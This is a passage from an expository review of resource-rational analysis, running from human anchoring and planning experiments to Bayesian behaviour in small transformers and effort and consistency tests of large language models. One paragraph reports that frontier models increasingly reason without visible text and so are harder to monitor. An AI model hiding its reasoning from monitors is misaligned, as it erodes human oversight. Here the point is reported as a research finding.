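*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) reports two online experiments that tested these predictions. Participants predicted when a commuter would board a bus. They knew the timetable and when he had reached the stop, and they had seen ten examples of earlier departures. Each prediction earned up to 100 points toward a cash bonus. Every participant completed four conditions, which combined a penalty of 0 or 30 points per second with a penalty of 0 or 10 points per unit of error. None of the conditions had a deadline.

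The first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, gave participants no anchor. The researchers inferred from the answers a starting point of about 7.5 minutes' delay. In the second experiment, 43 participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which was 3 minutes after either the first or the second bus was due. The table gives the average adjustment as a percentage of the distance from the inferred starting point to the actual departure.

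| | No anchor, errors free | No anchor, errors costly | Anchor, errors free | Anchor, errors costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6 | 57.8 | 30.0 | 44.4 |
| Time costly | 19.6 | 42.5 | 24.5 | 32.0 |

In both experiments, people adjusted less when the penalty for taking longer was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. The researchers set these penalties beforehand, so they couldn't have chosen them to fit the results. This is good evidence that people respond to the penalties in the predicted direction.

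It is weaker evidence that they find the best trade-off. When participants lost points for time but not for errors, anyone who cared only about points should have clicked immediately without adjusting, but participants still covered a fifth to a quarter of the distance. They evidently cared about accuracy for reasons other than the points, and nobody measured how much they cared.

The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own because the actual departures depended partly on chance. Even the best possible predictor would guess too late for the earliest buses and too early for the latest, so some of the shortfall from 100 percent is not due to anchors, though this doesn't explain the differences between conditions.

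The second experiment also raises doubts about whether people started from the suggested times. In the researchers' example the buses were due 20 minutes apart, so the two suggested times were too. But the starting points inferred from the answers were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, only 3 minutes apart. The suggestions did shift the average prediction, from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes, but participants seem not to have simply started from them. Lieder and colleagues add that with only two levels of each cost, they can't tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

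### Deciding from one sample

Imagining one possible outcome and acting on it takes even less effort. Vul, Goodman and colleagues argue in *One and Done?* (2014) that people often do this, and that it can be the best use of their time.

Vul and colleagues draw some of their evidence from a study in which people guessed totals from partial information, such as a cake's total baking time, given that it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best Bayesian estimate. Individual guesses varied widely, but people gave each answer about as often as it was likely to be true under the Bayesian probabilities. This pattern would appear if each person drew one sample from the Bayesian distribution and reported it. Differences in what people know about cakes could produce a similar spread, but Vul and colleagues also cite experiments in which several guesses by the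 same person had independent errors, as separate samples would.

In another study, participants learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted new ones. The proportion who put each object in a given category almost exactly matched the probability calculated by an ideal Bayesian agent, which averages over every possible sorting rule. But most participants' individual answers looked as if they had picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout.

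A small calculation shows why one sample may be enough. Suppose that an agent must repeatedly choose between two answers, that its beliefs give the better answer a 70 percent chance of being right, and that it can use these beliefs only by sampling from them. With one sample it picks the better answer 70 percent of the time, so it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples and a majority vote it is right 61 percent of the time, and with a hundred it is right almost 70 percent of the time. If giving an answer takes ten times as long as drawing a sample, then in the time needed for 1,000 samples the agent gets:

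| Samples per decision | Decisions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a blind guess) | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 91 | 53 |
| 3 | 77 | 47 |
| 100 | 9 | 6 |

Higher stakes should make it worthwhile to draw more samples if the value of time stays the same. Lieder and Griffiths report that this fits studies in which larger payments shifted people from choosing options in proportion to their chances of success toward always choosing the best one.

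Whether such an agent still counts as Bayesian depends partly on the definition. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued in 2008 that a model with two samples per person differs in kind from one in which people use the whole distribution. Vul and colleagues answer that drawing a few samples can be the rational way to approximate the whole distribution. The two views agree about group averages but not about individuals. A theory of the ideal agent would predict the group's average well but most individual answers badly.

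### Watching people plan

Most of a person's planning cannot be seen in their final choice, so four experiments used mouse clicks to record steps of planning. Participants steered a spider along a three-step route through a web. Each location in the web added or subtracted 5 or 10 points, and participants could see its value only by clicking on it and waiting three seconds. There were only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so the clicks revealed far more about a participant's strategy than the route did.

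The best strategy uncovers the point most likely to improve the choice of route, taking into account what later clicks might reveal, and stops when no further click is worth the wait. Participants' clicks broadly fitted this strategy, and no single rule of thumb, such as always exploring the most promising route first, described them throughout. Participants also changed how they planned when the structure of the environment changed. But they uncovered points in the order the spider would reach them more often than the best strategy would.

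Lieder and Griffiths cite earlier work on planning in which people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, but their planning steps agreed with those of the best strategy only about 55 percent of the time. Many strategies can earn nearly the same score, so even if we knew that a system was close to bounded-optimal, we might still be wrong about nearly half of the steps it takes to reach an answer.

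### Costs chosen after the fact

The recipe's final step, revising the assumptions and trying again, gives the researcher a lot of freedom. Griffiths and colleagues note that Anderson told researchers to iterate if the predictions were off but didn't say when to give up. In the 2020 version, the researcher may stop when the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still deviate from the predictions.

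Critics object that with this much freedom almost any behavior can be made to look optimal. In the bus example, a person who takes two steps is behaving optimally if the penalty per step is between 1.28 and 1.6 minutes of error, and so is a person who takes twenty if the penalty is between 0.023 and 0.029. If the researcher infers the penalty from the number of steps, no number of steps can count against the theory. Ortega and Braun's formula has the same weakness when an observer can choose the utilities freely.

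Lieder's own fits to older data show the problem. In one experiment, people adjusted their estimates by 101 percent of the distance to the correct value when they had nothing else to do, but by only 72 percent while they were memorizing eight letters. Lieder's model gives 102 and 83 percent. To get these figures, he estimated a separate time cost for each condition, 0.003 percent of the cost of error without the letters and 4.58 percent with them. The second is about 1,500 times the first, and nothing apart from the estimates themselves supports such a large difference. The model does better at predicting which questions memorizing letters would affect most, something the two costs don't directly determine. It accounted for 93 percent of that variation, though across only seven questions.

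Researchers can limit this freedom by taking the costs from another source. Lieder did this for an experiment on estimating the date of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. The experimenter added 400 to the last three digits of each student's phone number to get a year, which served as the anchor. The student said whether the defeat came before or after that year, and then estimated the date. Lieder reused the step size and time cost from a different experiment and measured people's beliefs about the date separately. The model correctly predicted that estimates would rise in a straight line with the anchor, but its predictions were too high for the highest anchors.

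The theory has also predicted a strategy before anyone had observed it. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best way to choose among bets when uncovering each payoff takes effort. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the rest, the search produced a new rule, which was to look only at the payoffs for the most probable outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule on the kind of problem where it was optimal.

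When the experimenter fixes the rewards, people can fall short of the best strategy. In one common task, they watch moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right. They choose when to answer and try to earn as many points per second as possible. The task determines the best moment to stop watching, but people watch for longer. A defender of the theory could add a dislike of mistakes to the model, but would then have to measure that dislike independently.

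### A method or a claim about people

Lieder and Griffiths call resource-rational analysis a "methodological device" and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Some critics reply that the device is often treated as a claim that people *are* resource-rational. Lieder and colleagues, for instance, end their report on the bus experiments by suggesting that the anchoring bias may not be a cognitive bias.

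Fitting the model doesn't establish that. Someone who stops after four steps may be stopping at the best point for a cost of 1 minute per step, or stopping too early for a cost of half a minute. Her estimates are the same either way, so only a separate measurement of the cost could show which is true. The critics add that nobody can apply the full standard, because it depends on every environment that a person and her ancestors have adapted to, and nobody can describe those.

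This objection does not defeat the more modest use of the method. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people's strategies won't be perfectly resource-rational, since evolution and learning have limits too. A researcher can still derive the best strategy, use it as a first guess and investigate where people depart from it. The planners' habit of looking ahead in order might point to a mental limit that the model left out. But anyone who proposes such a limit needs to test it on new data, because otherwise it is just another assumption chosen after the fact.

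Davis raises a different objection in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. Researchers tend to assume that the mind represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution and to look only for the best way to approximate calculations with it. But a mind could also save effort by representing the problem differently. Davis points out that for many common problems even an approximate Bayesian answer is intractable, and that rules unrelated to Bayesian inference sometimes do better with the same resources. The best sampling strategy may therefore be far from the best strategy available to a brain.

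### Which costs matter to a network?

The method needs a description of the machine and a measure of the time or other resources each strategy uses. A trained network is easier to describe than a brain, because engineers know exactly how many layers and weights it has and how much arithmetic it performs, whereas a psychologist has to guess what a brain's elementary operations are. But a person who stops thinking early can spend the time on something else, while a standard network does the same amount of arithmetic within a single token whether its weights implement a simple rule or a complicated one, so the simple rule saves no time.

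The constraints that shape what a network learns arise during training. Different skills must share a limited number of weights, and gradient descent finds some solutions much sooner than others, which in effect penalizes the slower ones. We can't tell from the architecture and the computing budget how strongly these constraints affect a particular skill.

Engineers know the penalty for computation when they set it themselves, as De Sabbata and colleagues did by subtracting a fixed amount of reward for every token of reasoning. This is similar to deducting 30 points per second and allows the same sort of test. Where nobody set the penalty, a researcher must estimate it from the network's behavior, with the same risk that some estimate could be found to fit any behavior. Researchers can address this risk in the same way, by estimating the penalty on some tasks and testing whether that fixed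 value predicts what the network does on others. This is most practical with small transformers (the type of network used in most language models), because researchers can design all of their training data and train them many times.

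## Experiments on small trained networks

If researchers train a network on a problem simple enough to solve exactly, they can check how close it comes to the best solution. Suppose a program picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tosses it 20 times, and then starts again with a new coin. A network learns to predict each toss. The *Bayes-optimal predictor* gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses of the current coin. A network with the lowest possible average log loss must make the same predictions.

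The weights stay fixed while the network reads a sequence, so it can adapt to a new coin only by *in-context learning*, which means using the earlier tosses in its input.

### Outputs and memories

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used this design to test how close ordinary training comes to Bayes-optimal behavior. According to an earlier theoretical argument, a network that fully optimizes such an objective is Bayes-optimal by construction, but ordinary training may not optimize it fully. The team trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandit problems. The networks' predictions were almost identical to the optimal ones, and in the bandit problems the networks earned almost the same reward as the optimal policy. Networks that started from different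 random weights behaved differently early in training, but all converged on the optimum.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained networks' memories with the optimal agent's. In a bandit problem whose arms give a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal agent has to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm. The researchers trained one network to translate the optimal agent's memory into the trained network's memory and another to translate back. Outputs computed from the translated memories were close to the original outputs. However, the translated memories themselves were often about as accurate for untrained networks, probably because a recurrent network with random weights already keeps a scrambled record of its inputs. Finding the right statistics in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to use them.

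The optimum also depends on what the engineers reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and produced agents that were sensitive to risk and acted differently when they lacked knowledge, much as people do with the urn of unknown composition in Ellsberg's experiment.

### Beliefs inside a transformer

A harder test is to predict a pattern in a network's activations before looking for it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the model but not its current state can keep a list $\eta$ of the states' probabilities, called a *belief state*. After token $x$, conditionalization gives

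$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One example repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 can infer that the random bit comes next. After 1 then 0, the 0 is equally likely to be the random bit or the start of a cycle. The next token is 1 with probability one half after either sequence, but the observer's belief states differ. After 0 then 1, the token after next must be 0, while after 1 then 0 it is 1 with probability three quarters.

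The researchers trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They used linear regression to look for the belief states in the network's 64-dimensional activations, and found a plane on which the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

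In another process, each pair of random bits is followed by a bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token, but the network represented them separately, even though it was trained only on next-token prediction. The true distances between belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 percent. The full pattern was spread over several layers and was not present in the last layer alone.

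*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers, and describes how attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, builds it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) address processes made of several parts. *Beliefs in feedback* proves that if beliefs about two interacting agents start out independent, they stay independent, so a network can store them separately without losing information. For agents with 10 hidden states each, that takes 20 numbers instead of 100. The transformers in its experiments learned to represent the beliefs separately. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, an off-the-shelf language model, forms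 belief states from prompts alone.

A network could also match the optimum by memorizing common cases. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) therefore used problems in which memorization is infeasible. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) instead tested an inference left out of training. It trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on sequences in which a parent variable influences two children. In one of three contexts, training never included inferring the parent from both children, but the networks still predicted the parent successfully.

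A trained network's agreement with Bayesian inference can weaken outside the range of its training. *Universal priors* (2026) found that a transformer was very close to the Bayes-optimal estimator for its training distribution. But on sequences of lengths not seen in training, its estimates resembled Bayesian estimates with the likelihood raised to some power, which gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does.

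### Two optimal predictors for one set of tasks

The supply of coins was unlimited. If the training data instead contain only a fixed number of tasks, the optimal predictor depends on whether future tasks will come from that fixed set or from the wider distribution it was drawn from. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the optimum in the first case the *memorizing predictor* and in the second the *generalizing predictor*. Both are Bayesian, but the memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's covers every task the distribution could produce.

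Suppose the training data come from two urns, one with 90 percent red balls and one with 20 percent, and the rest are blue. The memorizing predictor works out which urn is more likely and averages their proportions accordingly. The generalizing predictor ignores the two urns and uses the coin rule. Their probabilities for red on the next draw are:

| Draws so far | Memorizing | Generalizing |
|---|---|---|
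| 2 red, 1 blue | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The draws in the second row probably come from a new urn that is about half red. The memorizing predictor can't represent such an urn, so it assigns nearly all its probability to whichever of its two memorized urns fits the draws less badly.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of task:

- In the urn task, there are 8 to 16 types of ball, and the network predicts each draw.
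- In linear regression, each task is a hidden list of weights that turns inputs into a noisy output. The memorizing predictor averages the training tasks' weights according to how well they fit the examples. The generalizing predictor estimates the weights from the examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.
- In classification, the network sees noisy items with labels and must then label another noisy version of one of them. The memorizing predictor compares it with every item in the training set and ignores the sequence. The generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the sequence and uses the labels of the closest ones.

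In all three, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. Networks trained on an intermediate number first generalized and later memorized, a change known as *transience*. Why they ever generalize is a puzzle, because training uses only the fixed set of tasks, on which the memorizing predictor has the lower loss.

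### Training loss against complexity

To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. Let $N$ be the number of training steps and $D$ the number of tasks. The log-odds in favor of memorizing are

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta},$$

and the network's prediction should be a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing one.

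Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term is the difference in complexity, $\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the sizes in bits of the two predictors' code and data after compression. The memorizing predictor's file includes a table of all the tasks, so it grows with $D$. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As training continues, the evidence in the loss term accumulates until it outweighs the complexity term.

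An ideal Bayesian would count every example in full, so its evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. A network's loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training, with each step reducing it less than the one before, so the researchers discount the evidence to $N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence.

For each combination of settings, they trained 11 networks on different numbers of tasks and fitted three parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, across all 11 runs. They used 80 percent of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ for fitting and kept the rest for testing. Averaged over 72 such sets of runs, the formula's predictions matched the networks' outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. An earlier method,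 which fitted a separate weight for every combination of $N$ and $D$, would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of these sets.

The switch to memorization should come when $\eta$ is zero, at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term is 20. Then $N^* = (20/0.1)^2 = 40{,}000$ steps. Doubling the complexity term to 40 quadruples $N^*$ to 160,000. Adding tasks usually also narrows the gap in loss, because a large enough collection of tasks resembles the full distribution. If the gap halves as well, the switch comes at 640,000 steps, 16 times the original number. A network whose training stopped at 100,000 steps would then appear to generalize permanently.

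With the original numbers, the memorizing predictor's weight rises from 6 percent at 30,000 steps to 91 percent at 50,000, so the change should be fairly sudden.

Wurgaft and colleagues checked both implications in the urn task. Behavior changed fastest near the predicted boundary, and the time before memorization grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. In the two longest runs, with 256 tasks for 2 million steps and 512 tasks for 10 million, the networks moved toward memorization more slowly than predicted. With a constant learning rate, many networks also stopped partway to the memorizing predictor. Lowering the rate during training helped only in some conditions. In regression, it worked after 500 warm-up steps but not after 5,000.

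### How much of the success belongs to the theory

The formula accounts for so much behavior with only three numbers and no access to the weights, which is impressive. It also avoids part of the problem with resource-rational models of people, in which researchers often fit the penalties for using resources after seeing the behavior. A compression program determines the file sizes, so nobody can choose them to fit the outputs. But $\beta$ can increase or decrease the effect of those sizes, and the researchers fitted it separately for each set of runs. Wider networks memorized more, which the formula describes with a lower fitted $\beta$ but doesn't predict. In three classification conditions, the file sizes gave the wrong answer for small numbers of tasks, and the researchers corrected this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five.

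The two constraints that make this an account of *limited* rationality come from observations of networks, not from a theory of what a rational learner with a given amount of computation should do. Earlier experiments had found that loss falls as a power law and that networks tend to learn simple functions first. Both constraints are also essential to the fit. Removing $\alpha$ brings the formula closer to an ideal Bayesian but makes it predict memorization much too early. Without $\beta$, the formula penalizes complexity far too heavily.

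The researchers also knew the two candidate predictors for the regression task, which Allan Raventós and colleagues had identified in 2023. Early in training, before either predictor describes the network well, the formula would imply that an untrained network generalizes perfectly, so Wurgaft and colleagues used a rule of thumb to exclude that period. They tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. The two predictors can differ most on new tasks, where a user would most want to know which one describes the network.

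Raventós and colleagues called the generalizing networks non-Bayesian, since the training data favor the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues call them approximately Bayesian, given a prior that favors simplicity. The formula's predictions matter more than the label. Because $\Delta L$ is positive, $\eta$ only rises during training, so a network that moved from memorizing to generalizing on these tasks would contradict the formula. Networks do make that move in *grokking*, where a network trained on modular arithmetic first memorizes the answers and much later finds a general method. Grokking lies outside the formula's assumptions, because both solutions then fit the training data about equally well, but it shows that networks don't always generalize before they memorize.

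### Other explanations of the same switch

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had reached a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. Its approximate log-odds for a simple solution over an accurate one are

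$$\Delta\lambda \log n - n\,\Delta\ell,$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $\Delta\ell$ is the accurate solution's advantage in loss and $\Delta\lambda$ is its extra complexity. Researchers estimate complexity here from how quickly the loss rises when they disturb the trained weights, so it depends on the network's architecture and they can't calculate it for an abstract predictor.

The formulas differ in how timing depends on complexity. If $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01 and $\Delta\lambda$ is 10, the preference switches at about 9,100 samples. Doubling $\Delta\lambda$ slightly more than doubles this, to about 19,800, whereas doubling the complexity term in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues quadruples the time when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The formulas don't compete directly, because Carroll and colleagues apply a result about Bayesian inference to gradient descent by analogy and make only qualitative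 predictions. In their regression experiments, networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, while those trained on 362 or more stayed close to it. As they expected, the measured complexity of memorizing rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression around where transience began, but it unexpectedly leveled off above 32 tasks. The theory also implies that every network should eventually memorize, and Carroll and colleagues leave open why some don't.

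Elmoznino and colleagues, in *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), explain why next-token training favors simplicity. They use *prequential coding*, which compresses a sequence by encoding each item with a model fitted to the items before it. The length of the code equals the total prediction loss over the sequence. With two colors of ball, for example, the coin rule gives seven reds in a row a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac78 = \frac18$, so the sequence takes 3 bits instead of 7 at even odds. A learner that quickly finds a simple pattern has a short code, and training on next-token loss favors short codes. The argument explains a general pressure toward simple explanations that fit, but doesn't determine when a network will stop generalizing.

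Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the switch without assuming that the two predictors compete. They studied kernel machines, which are simpler learners that combine fixed features of their input and never learn new ones. As the amount of data grows, these machines learn polynomials of increasing degree. In the regression task they first learn the average of the training tasks, then terms that multiply three inputs together, which are enough to approximate ridge regression, and only later the higher-degree terms that memorizing requires. Generalization is therefore a stage on the way to memorization. This account led to a new prediction that removing the higher-order statistical irregularities from a set of tasks would delay memorization in transformers even if the number of tasks stayed the same, and experiments confirmed it.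 The compressed table of tasks should be about as large either way, so the complexity term of Wurgaft and colleagues would not by itself predict the delay.

### The path of training

A trade-off between loss and complexity also does not describe how training moves from one solution to another. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them without first reaching the best generalizing strategy. Networks trained on more chains first formed an *induction head*, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts whatever tended to follow them.

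Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed the circuit early or didn't form it within 50,000 steps. Slowing learning in one part of that circuit roughly doubled the threshold. The data, the architecture and the two predictors stayed the same, so the loss gap and the file sizes did too. Someone could refit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the new results, but the formula would not have predicted them. Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to a race in which the first circuit to become useful receives most of the later adjustments.

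They also propose an answer to the question that Carroll and colleagues left open. The delay before a generalizing network memorizes grew so steeply with the number of chains that it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. They suggest that beyond this number, the network can't encode the chains well enough to memorize them.

Their work also provides evidence that the network uses the information it represents, which regression on activations can't do. In memorizing networks, one layer averages information from the whole sequence into a summary that represents the probability of each training chain. When the researchers replaced the summary of one chain's sequence with that of another's, the network predicted according to the second chain. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) likewise compares hidden states with the exact Bayesian probabilities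 of the training tasks. But memorization and in-context learning aren't always separate strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* found that the strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning was a hybrid that still used the context and shared some of in-context learning's circuits.

### A bound without fitted parameters

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, returned to the urn task and derived how much data each predictor requires instead of fitting it. Suppose there are $D$ urns with $K$ types of ball, and the training set has $N$ sequences of $T$ draws. A Bayesian learner that makes the best possible use of these data still has a higher loss than a predictor that knows every urn. On average, the excess is approximately

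$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT},$$

or half the number of unknown proportions divided by the number of draws. With 512 urns, 32 types of ball and sequences of 128 draws, there are 15,872 unknown proportions. After 12,400 sequences, which contain 100 draws for each of them, the excess is about 0.005. The generalizing predictor is much easier to learn, because the data it requires depend on the number of types and not on the number of urns. With enough urns it therefore appears first. The losses of trained transformers followed the predicted curve with no fitted parameters.

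No learner can do better with the same data, averaged over randomly chosen urns, so the result also limits networks that aren't Bayesian in any sense. If a network's average excess loss is well below 0.005 in this example, its training data must have contained more information than the experimenter thought. The result depends on the numbers of urns, ball types, sequences and draws, which the experimenter can count. For ordinary text, nobody knows what would correspond to the urns or how many there are.

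## Tests of large language models

Nobody can calculate the best possible predictor of ordinary text, so researchers can't measure how far a large language model falls short of it, as they can in problems about coin flips or draws from urns. They can still test whether a model uses more computation on harder problems, and whether its probabilities follow rules that apply to every ideal agent, whatever data the agent has seen. Such results test a normative theory only if the theory predicted them, because a theory used only as a standard of comparison is compatible with any result.

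### Working harder on larger puzzles

Engineers can train a model to limit its reasoning by subtracting some reward for each token. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models also adjust their effort when no reward depends on it. In each of their 3,000 puzzles, two of up to 16 variables determine an output by a stated rule, such as "the output is 1 if both variables are 1". The model must identify the two variables from the results of several trials. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that each rules out. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with 16.

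The researchers ran DeepSeek R1 and V3 and two versions of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. All four mostly tested pairs when there were three variables, and used elimination more often as the number grew. (Another language model classified the written solutions, and it agreed with human labels in 86 percent of a sample of 100.)

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any explicit reward for it. They didn't work out which strategy would be best, so their experiment supports only the weaker claim that these models adapt their strategy to the size of the problem. The two strategies take about the same number of steps in the worst case. The argument that elimination is more demanding rests on the memory needed for a long list of pairs, and nobody measured how much of a network's resources that memory uses.

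The missing calculation matters for one of their main findings. The models used elimination less often under the rule "exactly one of the two is 1", and the Qwen models hardly used it at all. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a trial ruling out less under this rule, which makes elimination not worth the effort. But if a trial sets 8 of the 16 variables to 1, then under the rule "both are 1", an output of 1 leaves 28 of the 120 pairs and an output of 0 leaves 92. Under "exactly one is 1", the two outputs leave 64 and 56. Averaged over all the pairs that might be the right one, about 77 pairs remain under the first rule and about 60 under the second, so a trial under "exactly one" rules out more pairs. But it never rules out a whole variable, so the model has to keep track of pairs. Testing pairs may still be the better choice, but only if keeping track takes enough effort.

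Puzzle size also explains little of the variation in strategy. The best statistical model, which used the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction, had a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means that these factors don't help predict the strategy and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Resource-rational analysis provided an interpretation of these results but no prediction. It didn't specify how many variables should make a model switch strategies, so no switching point could have counted against it.

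Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, did calculate the minimum cost of a sequence of actions sufficient for a task. They define an agent's redundancy as its cost above that minimum, divided by the minimum. On 121 simulated software edits, a policy that reads every file before acting had an average redundancy of 12.9, and its redundancy reached 22.1 on the simplest edits. These figures don't describe language models, because the policy is a hand-written program.

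The researchers also gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, five edits to make in a real software library of ten files. Even when told to read everything first, it opened only about one to four files. When told to estimate the size of the task before starting, it used 18 percent fewer tokens than when told to read everything, and 4 percent fewer than with a plain instruction. The three instructions made little difference on the two simplest edits. With only three runs per task, this is a case study, but it suggests that the excess effort is much smaller in a real model than in the simulation. Here too, the theory was used only as a standard for judging the model's behavior.

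An earlier test, *Resource-rational moral judgment* by Wu, Ren and colleagues, did start from a prediction: people follow simple moral rules when little is at stake and think through the consequences when more is. In one of its two stories, a doctor faces a line of ten patients, and the first in line never has the most serious condition. When the researchers made all the conditions more serious, people's approval of treating the first patient first fell from 5.6 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's approval fell from 7.0 to 6.5, and its approval of treating someone else first rose from 3.4 to 4.8. In open-ended answers, however, GPT-4 always kept to the rule of treating the first patient first. GPT-3.5's judgments didn't shift significantly in either story, and those of Mixtral, an open-weight model, shifted on only one of four questions.

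The prediction was correct for people and partly correct for GPT-4, but the reason can't have been the same. The researchers told the models to give each judgment as a single number, so GPT-4 could not think for longer when the stakes were high. It may have reproduced a pattern in what people write about such cases.

### What a token measures

Hu and colleagues measured effort by counting characters of visible text. Output length is a good measure of cost for a user who pays by the token, but a worse measure of how much computation went into the answer. A puzzle with 16 variables and 10 trials contains 160 input values, and the network runs them all through every layer before it writes a word. It may already work out part of the solution during this processing.

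In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Counting written tokens therefore underestimates how much computation a model does, probably by more as models improve. If a model writes little about a hard puzzle, it may have worked out the answer internally or guessed. Models can also write more reasoning than a problem needs, since a small network that decides when to stop can cut some models' reasoning by about half with no loss of accuracy.

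The puzzles do provide some evidence that the text was useful. When Hu and colleagues made models answer directly, accuracy collapsed almost as soon as the puzzles grew. But the researchers acknowledge that models may write more on larger puzzles because they can't otherwise keep track of intermediate results, rather than because they allocate effort where it is worthwhile. Both explanations predict longer text for larger puzzles. A clearer test would vary the penalty for each token while keeping the puzzle the same, as the experiments on people did with time.

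### Forecasts that a trader can exploit

The test in logical induction is whether a trader makes unlimited profits from a model's beliefs. No tester can wait long enough to see this, but a tester can ask the model several related questions and calculate whether a trader could be sure of *some* profit from the answers.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten tests of this kind. The simplest asks for the probability of an event and, in a separate query, for the probability that it won't happen. Suppose that the answers are 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers treat these as the opening prices of an automated market maker that accepts bets at gradually changing prices. A trader can push the first price down to about 0.45 and the second down to about 0.55, and will then gain about one cent whether or not the event happens. The guaranteed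 profit depends on more than how far the sum is from 1:

| Event | Opposite | Sum | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 | \$0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | \$0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | \$0.057 |

The last pair is worse than the second because the model gives the opposite a probability near zero but gives the event itself only 89 percent.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58 percent of the pairs they built from real forecasting questions, and on 56 percent when they only reworded a question.

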